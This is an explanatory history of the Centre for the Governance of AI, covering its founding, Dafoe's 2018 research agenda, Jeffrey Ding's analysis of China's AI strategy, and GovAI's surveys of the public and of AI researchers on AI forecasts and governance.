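# The Centre for the Governance of AI: from Oxford research group to independent institute

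## How GovAI began and what it set out to study

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a non-profit research institute with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study what governments and companies should do about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), publish their findings, and advise officials and AI developers who ask for help. It also trains people in this work, mainly through three-month fellowships. GovAI calls itself a think tank and says its subjects include the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biosecurity, the regulation of the most advanced systems, the effect of AI on jobs, and competition between the United States and China. GovAI (2026) reported 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spending of $11.9 million that year, almost twice the 2024 figure.

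### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI began with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who taught at Yale. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, his work there covered peace between great powers, and reputation and honour as motives for war. His AI group at Yale was small. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving and now GovAI's largest funder, recommended $299,320 for Yale to support his research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's relocation, since he planned to do part of the work in Oxford.

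His host in Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's future. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of FHI by one of its researchers, Sandberg (2024) writes that Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program. The programme became FHI's largest team, then left the university in 2021.

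Histories of GovAI, including its own, give different founding years because no single act founded it. GovAI now counts from the Yale group. Its *Annual Report 2024* dates the work to 2016, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote at the start of 2026 that GovAI was founded ten years earlier. Counting from the Oxford programme gives 2017. The present name dates from 2018, when the programme became the "Center for the Governance of AI", a change that GovAI said at the time was meant to signal growth.

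The moves also overlapped. Dafoe (2018) presented an early version of his research plan in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford that January, while he was still an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at FHI. By May he was director of the new Center, and he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that almost a dozen people worked there. That figure must have included affiliates, since the annual report for 2018 lists only five full-time researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces the programme further back, to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that Bostrom started in 2015, though Sandberg dates that centre to 2016.

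### Why FHI wanted political scientists

FHI's central subject was existential risk, the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its long-term potential. Its staff were mostly philosophers, mathematicians and scientists. When they began working seriously on AI, around 2011, they first hired researchers in AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems reliable and keeping them under control. Sandberg recalls a growing sense that solving the technical problem "might not be enough". Someone would still have to ensure that developers built and released AI safely, which he calls an entirely separate set of problems.

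Sandberg is talking about development and deployment here, not politics. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by three FHI researchers, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the political part of the argument clearer. It models a contest between AI projects that can trade safety for speed, and shows that a winner-takes-all prize can push them towards haste. A safety technique that delays a developer by six months is of little use if the developer believes a rival will take the lead in that time. People who study war and treaties have long worked on how trust, threats and agreements might persuade a rival to wait as well.

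Dafoe and his colleagues therefore studied the 1946 plans for international control of nuclear technology. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI would be harder to govern, for two reasons. First, the world could do without nuclear energy, useful as it was, whereas AI could bring gains in every sector of the economy, so the incentive to develop it is much stronger. Second, the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 identified steps in the nuclear cycle that a country has no reason to take unless it wants a bomb, so inspectors could focus on those steps. It is harder to single out dangerous steps in AI development, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

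### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe drafted a plan for the new field in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) defines the governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" to best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. Dafoe distinguishes this from AI safety, which deals with how engineers build a system. Governance deals with the setting in which they build and use it, including whether they have the time, incentives and training to do it well.

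He illustrates the definition with a scenario set a year in the future. A leading laboratory concludes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. It does not know which ability will arrive first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. He asks what the laboratory and governments should do, and what would stop competitors from cutting corners to catch up. The governance problem is to prepare for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of AI.

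Dafoe lists four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship impossible to dislodge. Shifts in military power could set off a war between great powers. Systems with broadly superhuman abilities could pursue goals that do not match human values. Competition could also gradually erode whatever people care about, because those who hold on to it fall behind. He treats all of these as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and says that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. He asserts that they are close to sufficient more than he argues for it. If making a superhuman system safe turns out to be harder than building it, which is one of the views he describes, good institutions can give researchers more time to work on safety but cannot guarantee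 that they succeed.

The agenda sorts research into three clusters, which Dafoe compares to the planning of a city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like dealing with developers, residents and businesses who want different things. Studying ideal governance is like drawing up the city that they would all choose if they could agree.

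One question about the technical landscape is whether AI will advance smoothly or in jumps. Dafoe gives a toy model in which progress depends on the scarcest of three inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), where X is algorithms, Y is computing power and Z is data. If Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, progress stays at 0 however much hardware and data people add. Once the missing algorithm arrives, progress jumps to 1. Researchers call the unused stock of the other inputs an overhang, and a large one would leave governments little warning. Another question is how much safety costs. Dafoe lists views ranging from a modest 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of developing a system, through 10 to 100 per cent, to more than the whole cost. Ordinary institutions may cope if safety is cheap and a small lead brings little advantage, but probably not if safety is expensive and a small lead decides everything.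 He also asks whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, because any agreement that relies on inspection would require this.

AI politics is the broadest area. Its questions include whether cheap surveillance will strengthen authoritarian governments, whether a few firms will capture most of the income from AI, and whether countries will respond by supporting national champions. Dafoe gave the most weight to races between states, and asked what would make cooperation possible. He conjectured that cooperation is more likely when the parties see a large common interest, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, lose little if the other side cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. He thought the last four conditions were harder to meet in AI than in other fields. He was somewhat reassured by what he called a "relatively cooperative relationship"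 between China and the West, compared with earlier arms races. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the American restrictions on chip exports to China from 2022 on.

Ideal governance is the study of what people would build together if they could cooperate, and Dafoe admits that it is the least developed of the three. Its questions include which values different cultures share and how an institution could be strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project without becoming a tyranny itself. He sees a tension here between security and autonomy, and does not claim to resolve it. A more practical question is which commitments people could make now, while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will end up rich. GovAI researchers later proposed one, the windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to share a large part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous.

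Work on cooperation also led to a separate organisation. In 2020 Dafoe and seven co-authors, six of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. GovAI says the paper urged AI researchers to work on systems that can cooperate and help others cooperate. Dafoe later co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by $15 million.

Dafoe says he concentrates on extreme risks in the agenda partly because he is writing for scholars, officials and donors who already give them priority. Many of these readers are in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He does not claim that such risks are likely. The people he specifically thanks include Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, so the field's developers and funders took part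 in the discussion from the start.

Ordinary regulation of AI companies, which would come to take up much of GovAI's time, gets very little space. It shares a page with public opinion, where the worry is that an alarmed public will push politicians into clumsy rules. Dafoe later added policy as a fourth heading in the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, to cover turning long-term goals into concrete near-term steps.

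### The vocabulary of the later work

In 2018, Dafoe wrote about "advanced" and "transformative" AI. GovAI's researchers now more often write about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have appeared, and a rule for frontier models has to allow for that. The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

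Compute is the hardware and processing used to train and run a model. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Dafoe counted compute among the main inputs to AI progress, along with talent, data, insight and money, and cited an estimate that the amount used for leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over five years. Unlike insight, compute requires chips and electricity that outsiders can count, a difference that matters to regulators.

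A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Testers may check whether it can guide a science graduate through making a virus, or break into a computer network on its own. A high score shows what the model could contribute to an attack, but not how likely an attack is, which also depends on who has access, what they want and what other obstacles they face.

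A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks will trigger which safeguards. A company might promise to tighten its security, or to hold back a model's release until better protections are in place, if an evaluation finds that the model has crossed a stated threshold. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which GovAI describes as a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unless a law requires otherwise, the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy.

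### How to judge a research group's influence

GovAI exists to help people make better decisions, so its value depends a good deal on whether they listen. That is hard to establish, since a ministry may adopt a rule because a researcher proposed it, because several groups did, or because its own staff already had the idea.

A group's own word is the weakest evidence of its influence. In its report for 2018, GovAI noted that more than 50 news outlets had covered a study of malicious uses of AI, but this shows that the study got attention, not that it affected any decision. Two years later, GovAI wrote that the windfall clause had inspired the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil-society groups, to start an initiative on shared prosperity. That may well be true, but the Partnership is better placed to say so, and an institute that depends on donations has reason to judge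 its own influence generously.

A citation is a little better as evidence because it comes from the government and anyone can look it up. When a government paper cites a GovAI study, someone involved in the drafting knew the study and thought it respectable. But officials also cite research to justify decisions they have already made, and readers can't tell from a footnote with twenty titles which of them mattered.

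GovAI reports that one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The post is on record, and an official role gives a researcher access and some power over the wording. But many people worked on the text, so it is unclear which passages would have been different without him.

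Matching text can help show whether GovAI influenced a law or company policy, provided the dates fit. If an unusual threshold or procedure appears first in a GovAI paper and later in the law or policy, influence is a serious possibility. A paper published afterwards can't have had any influence unless the drafters had already seen an earlier draft. Similarities in general ideas are weak evidence because many people have the same ideas. Even a close match is ambiguous if the paper's co-authors worked for the company or government concerned, since they may have brought the idea to GovAI.

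The best evidence is testimony from the people who made the decision, especially if they can say what they would have done otherwise. Officials rarely go on record in such detail, and any ties they have to GovAI also matter. GovAI lists former participants in its programmes at the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the three frontier developers named above. Praise from a former fellow is weaker evidence than praise from an official with no such tie.

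## The 2018 study of China's AI strategy

Answering Dafoe's questions about races between states required knowing what China was doing, and much of the evidence was in Chinese. In March 2018, five months before the research agenda came out, GovAI published a report by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford and now a political scientist at George Washington University and a member of GovAI's board. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) examines the AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to have an output of 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion).

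A Chinese market research firm expected the industry's output to reach about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the target of 150 billion for 2020 meant growing tenfold in three years. Ding added that the State Council might have started from a different estimate, because "core" AI was not clearly distinguished from related industries.

He worked from government plans, Chinese market reports and a November 2017 book on AI strategy by researchers at the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government institute. He translated passages himself and talked to people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions. For chips and company takeovers, he relied more on Western newspapers, consultancies and US government reports.

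Ding wrote the report in response to four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that Beijing directed everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed AI ethics or safety.

### The plan and its predecessors

Much of the 2017 plan came from earlier policy. Ding traced its methods to a 2006 science plan, which set aside about 500 billion yuan for research and launched 16 "megaprojects". In 2016 a five-year plan for strategic industries ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks, and in February 2017 the government made AI a megaproject too. Local governments had also begun to act before the State Council issued the national plan. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier.

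The large role of private companies was new. Ding compared AI with biotechnology, which the state had promoted in much the same way since the 1980s. The genomics company BGI raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what the internet company Alibaba had raised. Companies as large as Alibaba had their own aims, and the government was looking for ways to control them, such as taking 1 per cent stakes with board seats.

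Ding also saw some evidence of infighting between ministries, although he inferred it from which agencies the documents named. An earlier AI plan had put four agencies in charge. The State Council assigned its own plan to an office under one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry then issued its own three-year plan, and by late 2017 the number of offices involved had grown to 15. An essay in American Affairs describes a division of labour between Beijing, the provinces and the cities, which suggests more coordination than Ding saw. Both accounts contradict the idea of a single chain of command.

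### The index

To compare China with the United States, Ding divided AI capability into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms (including talent), and the commercial AI sector. He measured each driver using one or more figures expressed as a share of the world total. He averaged the figures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight to produce what he called the AI Potential Index. A score of 17 means a country has roughly 17 per cent of the world's AI capability.

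| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing of firms making reprogrammable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies (2017); investment (2012–2016); funding of start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
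| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Hardware was China's weakest point. None of its ten largest chipmakers specialised in graphics processors, the best chips for training AI, while four of the American top ten did. Ding concluded that catching up "may take a long time, if it happens at all". China also had about half as many AI experts as the United States, and fewer of them had long experience.

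Ding was less sure than many commentators that data gave China a big advantage. China's rules kept foreign companies away from Chinese data, but they also made it harder to pool data across borders. One analyst considered China's new privacy standard of January 2018 stricter in places than European law.

The index is most useful for testing arguments. Qi Lu, then a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that data mattered most and that China would therefore come out ahead. Ding calculated that data would have to count for "over four times" as much as each other driver for the two countries' scores to be equal, but his own figures give a higher multiple of about 5.2. If data has weight *w* and the other drivers have weight 1, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6.

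The ranking also holds under both of the conflicting estimates Ding found for China's share of world AI investment, 6.6 per cent and 33 per cent. Using the higher estimate, with its matching American figure, raises China's score only to 19 and leaves the American score at 33.

But the scores measure inputs, so they are weak evidence of how good either country's AI was. Some of the measures are also crude. Ding used the number of phone users as a stand-in for data only because he could not find comparable figures for data itself. Averaging also assumes that plenty of data can make up for a shortage of chips. In the toy model from Dafoe's agenda, progress depends on the scarcest input, and under that rule China would score 5.8 and the United States 5.5. That result is not credible, but it shows how much the scores depend on how one combines the drivers. Ding called the index a first cut and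 said that the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact numbers.

His evidence on ethics and safety was thinner. The Tencent and CAICT book called for "strong regulations" on AI, and it also presented leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to gain a strategic advantage. Chinese scholars were debating the law. But only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions. The evidence refuted the claim that there was no discussion in China, but it didn't show that the discussion affected what companies built.

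### Readers, translations and language models

GovAI's web page for *Deciphering China's AI Dream* lists coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*. Ding later testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, though by then he was presenting a newer argument about how technology spreads (Ding 2023). The invitation shows that policymakers in Washington wanted to hear from him, but they did not follow his advice, as shown by his continued complaints that they are fixated on stopping advanced technology from leaking to China.

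He also began to publish his translations in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI. Ding (2019) explained in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that he did so because Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western AI news within a day or two, while English-speaking readers had nothing comparable for Chinese news. His advice in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* is to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing". Every issue is free, supported by readers who can afford to pay. The newsletter had reached issue 361 by June 2026.

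GovAI returned to the subject of China's AI industry in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, with *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. The best models did well on English-language tests, and one, Inspur's Yuan 1.0, had used about 12 per cent more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-3. Other developers ran short of compute. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model at about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, and Alibaba cut a planned 120-day training run to 35 days. The developers of only three of the 26 models said that they had trained them without chips from the American company Nvidia, which is consistent with the hardware weakness Ding had found in 2018.

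Ding and Xiao also pointed out that WuDao 2.0, from a state-backed laboratory in Beijing, was a family of separate models, not the single model ten times the size of GPT-3 that English-language reports had described. No paper clearly described a model of the advertised size. Of the 26 papers or announcements, 12 discussed bias, misuse, environmental harm or similar ethical issues. That is stronger evidence than one book, although Ding and Xiao warned against taking such passages at face value.

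### Invention and diffusion

In 2018 Ding compared AI to electricity because both had uses everywhere, and his later work develops the comparison. He wrote two papers with Dafoe. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021) is about when a government should treat a technology as strategic, and *Engines of Power* (2023) is about how electricity changed armies. Ding applied the idea to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

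Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies because they keep improving, spread to most industries, and make other inventions more useful. They also take decades to raise productivity, because each industry has to work out how to use them. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals, whereas the usual theory is that it rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries. He argues that this spread depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, and he calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure".

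His evidence is historical. Germany had the leading chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because machine tools spread through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet computers spread further and faster through the American economy. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, applied the same test to China and argued that observers who count patents and papers overrate the country. By that standard, his 2018 index had a large gap, because it counted researchers, companies and investment but did not measure how many businesses used AI.

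In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) praised Ding's book and raised several objections. Daniel Drezner argued that the book's theory is of little use to governments if they can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and if the benefits come decades after a politician has left office. Ding replied that researchers can spot candidates early, for instance by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. He added that governments can at least avoid harming themselves, as the United States would by turning away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers.

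Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen thought Ding was inferring good institutions from good results. Ding conceded that he had not specified which institutions work. He said their form had changed from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, while their function had stayed the same. This doesn't really answer the objection, because once a country has succeeded, it is easy to find something that served the function.

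David Kang argued that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match the US economy. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's at its peak, compared with about 65 per cent for China now. But Kang's arithmetic is right, and China has more room to grow than Japan ever had.

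Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding does not address this in his reply, though it may be the most serious problem for applying his theory to AI. If AI systems can do the work of adapting AI to each industry, a large supply of engineers is less of an advantage.

### The early judgements in 2026

Chinese models have come closer to American ones than the 2018 index would have suggested. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index 2026, the best Chinese model was 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking in which users vote for the answer they prefer. Such votes are a limited test of how well models handle the hardest work, and a report by the bank JPMorganChase still puts the United States ahead in frontier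 models. Even so, the title of an essay that Ding wrote with Xiao and Helen Toner in 2023, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, would be hard to defend now.

His judgement on hardware has held up better. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) puts Chinese developers of the most advanced lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips, about ten years behind the Dutch company ASML. Chinese firms have still gained ground at home, where their share of the market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10 to 21 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). American export controls have added to the difficulty. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), describes a Chinese industry still working around a shortage of compute.

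Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, more than American ones, and Ding warned that such a boom could end in a bust. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by CIW, although Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. Chinese researchers published 812 papers on responsible AI that year, against 394 from the United States. CAICT, whose researchers helped write the 2017 book, now runs AI safety evaluations, according to Ding's newsletter.

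Adoption is the hardest to judge. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding wrote that Chinese businesses had been slow to take up industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Yet China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. This partly reflects the size of its manufacturing sector, and robots are only one item on his list, but it is difficult to call that pace slow. The government also has an "AI+" programme to bring AI into every sector. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI Takes Off* (2026) links the programme to the government's hopes of raising productivity as growth slows.

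Some Chinese analysts accept Ding's premise but reject his conclusion about China. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* argues that China does not need to make the first breakthroughs, because its strength is applying them on a large scale. A better test would be how many ordinary Chinese and American firms use AI in their daily work, and whether it makes them more productive. Under Ding's theory, the effect on productivity could take decades to appear.

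## Surveys of the public, AI researchers and officials

The belief that China was winning in AI, which Ding had written his report to correct, was fairly common among ordinary Americans. In June 2018, three months after his report came out, GovAI had the polling firm YouGov survey American adults. Zhang and Dafoe reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Some respondents compared American AI research with that of other industrialised countries, and 46 per cent of them rated it above average or best in the world. Others were asked the same about Chinese research, and 52 per cent gave it one of those ratings. Zhang and Dafoe compared these answers with Ding's estimate that China had about half of America's AI capability.

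### The American public

Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, told the Future of Life Institute that she and Dafoe ran the survey because they believed AI would affect every part of society. They also expected public opinion to gain influence over AI policy, as it had over immigration and trade. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people online between 6 and 14 June and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population by gender, age, race and education.

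Zhang and Dafoe first explained to respondents what AI was, with five examples drawn from a list of 14, such as translation and the diagnosis of disease. 41 per cent then supported developing AI, 22 per cent opposed it, 28 per cent neither supported nor opposed it and 10 per cent did not know. Support rose with education and income, from 33 per cent in households earning less than $30,000 a year to 59 per cent in those earning more than $100,000. More men (47 per cent) than women (35 per cent) supported it. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic.

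A much larger share, 82 per cent, agreed that AI and robots "require careful management". Zhang and Dafoe took the question from a European Union survey, in which 88 per cent had agreed, and tried it with "AI", "robots" and both together. The wording made no real difference. But the result is weak evidence of which policies people want, because few people would oppose managing a technology carefully, and a person can agree with the statement without wanting new laws.

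Each respondent then rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage five problems from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Every problem averaged between 2 and 3. Respondents gave the highest ratings to surveillance that violates privacy, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. They rated failures of critical AI systems, which the questionnaire described as killing at least a tenth of humanity, lower than AI that acts against its users' values, for example by physically harming someone. Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents gave lower ratings to harms they thought unlikely. If so, the ranking reflects both how bad a problem would be and how likely respondents thought it was.

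Respondents did not have much trust in any of the organisations. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49 per cent had the same confidence in the US military. On managing AI, 41 per cent had that level of confidence in technology companies and 26 per cent in the federal government. Respondents trusted Facebook least, and more than four in ten said they had no confidence in it at all.

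Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent put the chance of this at 54 per cent by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers into one curve, the chance reached 50 per cent in 2026.

There are two reasons not to take these numbers literally. Zhang and Dafoe replaced every "don't know" with the average answer, which probably explains why the median and the mean for 2028 are both 54 per cent. The same respondents also gave 15 global disasters such high odds that about eight would be expected within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe thought people might have been drawn to the middle of the scale, which could also have distorted the AI forecasts.

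More people expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity (34 per cent) than to benefit it (26 per cent). The 34 per cent includes 12 per cent who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

Before GovAI existed, FHI was already asking experts when they expected advanced AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents estimated that the chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would reach 50% between 2040 and 2050.

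*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors included Dafoe and Zhang, defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In May and June 2016 the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. On average, respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years (by 2061).

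Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in autumn 2019 with 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They relaxed the definition so that machines had to outperform the median worker on more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The table gives the year in which each group's combined forecast reached a given probability, calculated using the 2022 paper's method.

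| Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2016 | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| New sample, 2019 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| The 49 matched respondents, in 2016 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| The same 49, in 2019 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

The first row does not match the dates that Grace and colleagues published, although it comes from the same answers. Each researcher had given three points, such as the chance of arrival within 10 years, and both teams fitted a curve through them. The curve, a gamma distribution, has two parameters, one for its shape and one for its scale. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves year by year:

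F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median shape and the median scale. This largely removes the influence of the few people who think AI could arrive very soon, which an average keeps. Using the median instead of the average moves the 50 per cent date only from 2061 to 2058, but it moves the 10 per cent date from 2025 to 2032, a difference of seven years for a government deciding how early it should be ready. Both methods also assume that the probability eventually reaches 100 per cent, so neither can represent a respondent who thinks AI may never arrive.

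The 49 people who answered twice put the arrival of high-level machine intelligence 14 years later the second time, but the change was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Differences between regions were far larger. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. That gap of 44 years is almost as long as the overall forecast.

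The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. But the estimate for jobs was 122 years (2138), compared with 45 years (2061) for tasks. Either date could have been the survey's headline result. The Asian-educated group, which expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, put the automation of one job, AI researcher, 109 years away. The team assigned the questions at random, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the groups should have roughly agreed. Perhaps people think of "every task" abstractly, while the name of a job brings to mind a person who would be hard to replace.

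### Researchers' views, and the researchers who did not answer

The 2019 questionnaire also covered politics and ethics. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the researchers' trust in institutions with that of the American public, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States rated the US military 0.73, while the public rated it 1.56. Researchers rated the United Nations 1.74, while the public rated it 1.06. The questions differed slightly, since the public rated institutions on developing or managing AI and the researchers rated them on shaping it, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps in opposite directions. Researchers were also much less concerned about competition between the United States and China, rating its importance 1.77, compared with the public's 2.52.

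Fifty-nine per cent of the researchers surveyed agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on weapons that can kill without human control, compared with 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up such weapons. An answer in a confidential survey doesn't commit anyone to act, but about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis project, and Google then let the contract lapse.

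Sixty-eight per cent of respondents in 2019 wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. Part of the increase may come from a change in how the surveys defined safety research. The 2016 definition was work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, with long-term existential risk among the examples. The 2019 definition was work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which is close to what most engineers already want.

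All these percentages describe only the people who replied. The 2021 paper reports 524 respondents out of 3,030 researchers contacted, including those from the 2016 survey, which is a response rate of 17 per cent. If all 524 answered the safety question and 68 per cent of them wanted a higher priority, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 94 per cent, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range, because the views of 83 per cent of those contacted would still be unknown.

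A low response rate distorts a survey's results when people's reasons for answering are connected with their answers, for example if people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also looked up a sample of researchers who had not replied, and found that they had more citations (4,528 on average, against 2,741 for those who had) and more years in the field. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates a researcher gave, so this imbalance probably did not shift the forecast much. However, the check covered only traits that appear on a CV, which usually doesn't show a person's interest in AI risk.

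Some respondents also dropped out partway through the 2019 survey. Only 296 gave usable forecasts, about 11 per cent of the authors whom Zhang and colleagues had contacted for the first time. Among the researchers they contacted again, 14 per cent of those who replied had studied in Asia, against 29 per cent of those who did not reply. Researchers educated in Asia had given the earliest dates in 2016, which may be why the 49 matched respondents gave later dates that year than the full sample.

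### The forecasts in late 2026

Both surveys of researchers included narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, which are easier to check than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers' 2016 answers implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An AI system beat top players at Texas hold 'em in July 2019, two years ahead of the forecast, and another passed the human standard on Atari games in March 2020, more than 13 years ahead. No system had beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, which researchers had expected to happen first. Most teams entering that contest were academic and had little computing power, so the delay may reflect a lack of effort as well as the difficulty of the task.

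The forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals by about 2060. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the researchers were wrong by more than 30 years about when AI could produce proofs of that difficulty. It is debatable whether AI has fully met the theorem-proving milestone, which also requires a machine to choose its theorems and to do all this routinely and on its own.

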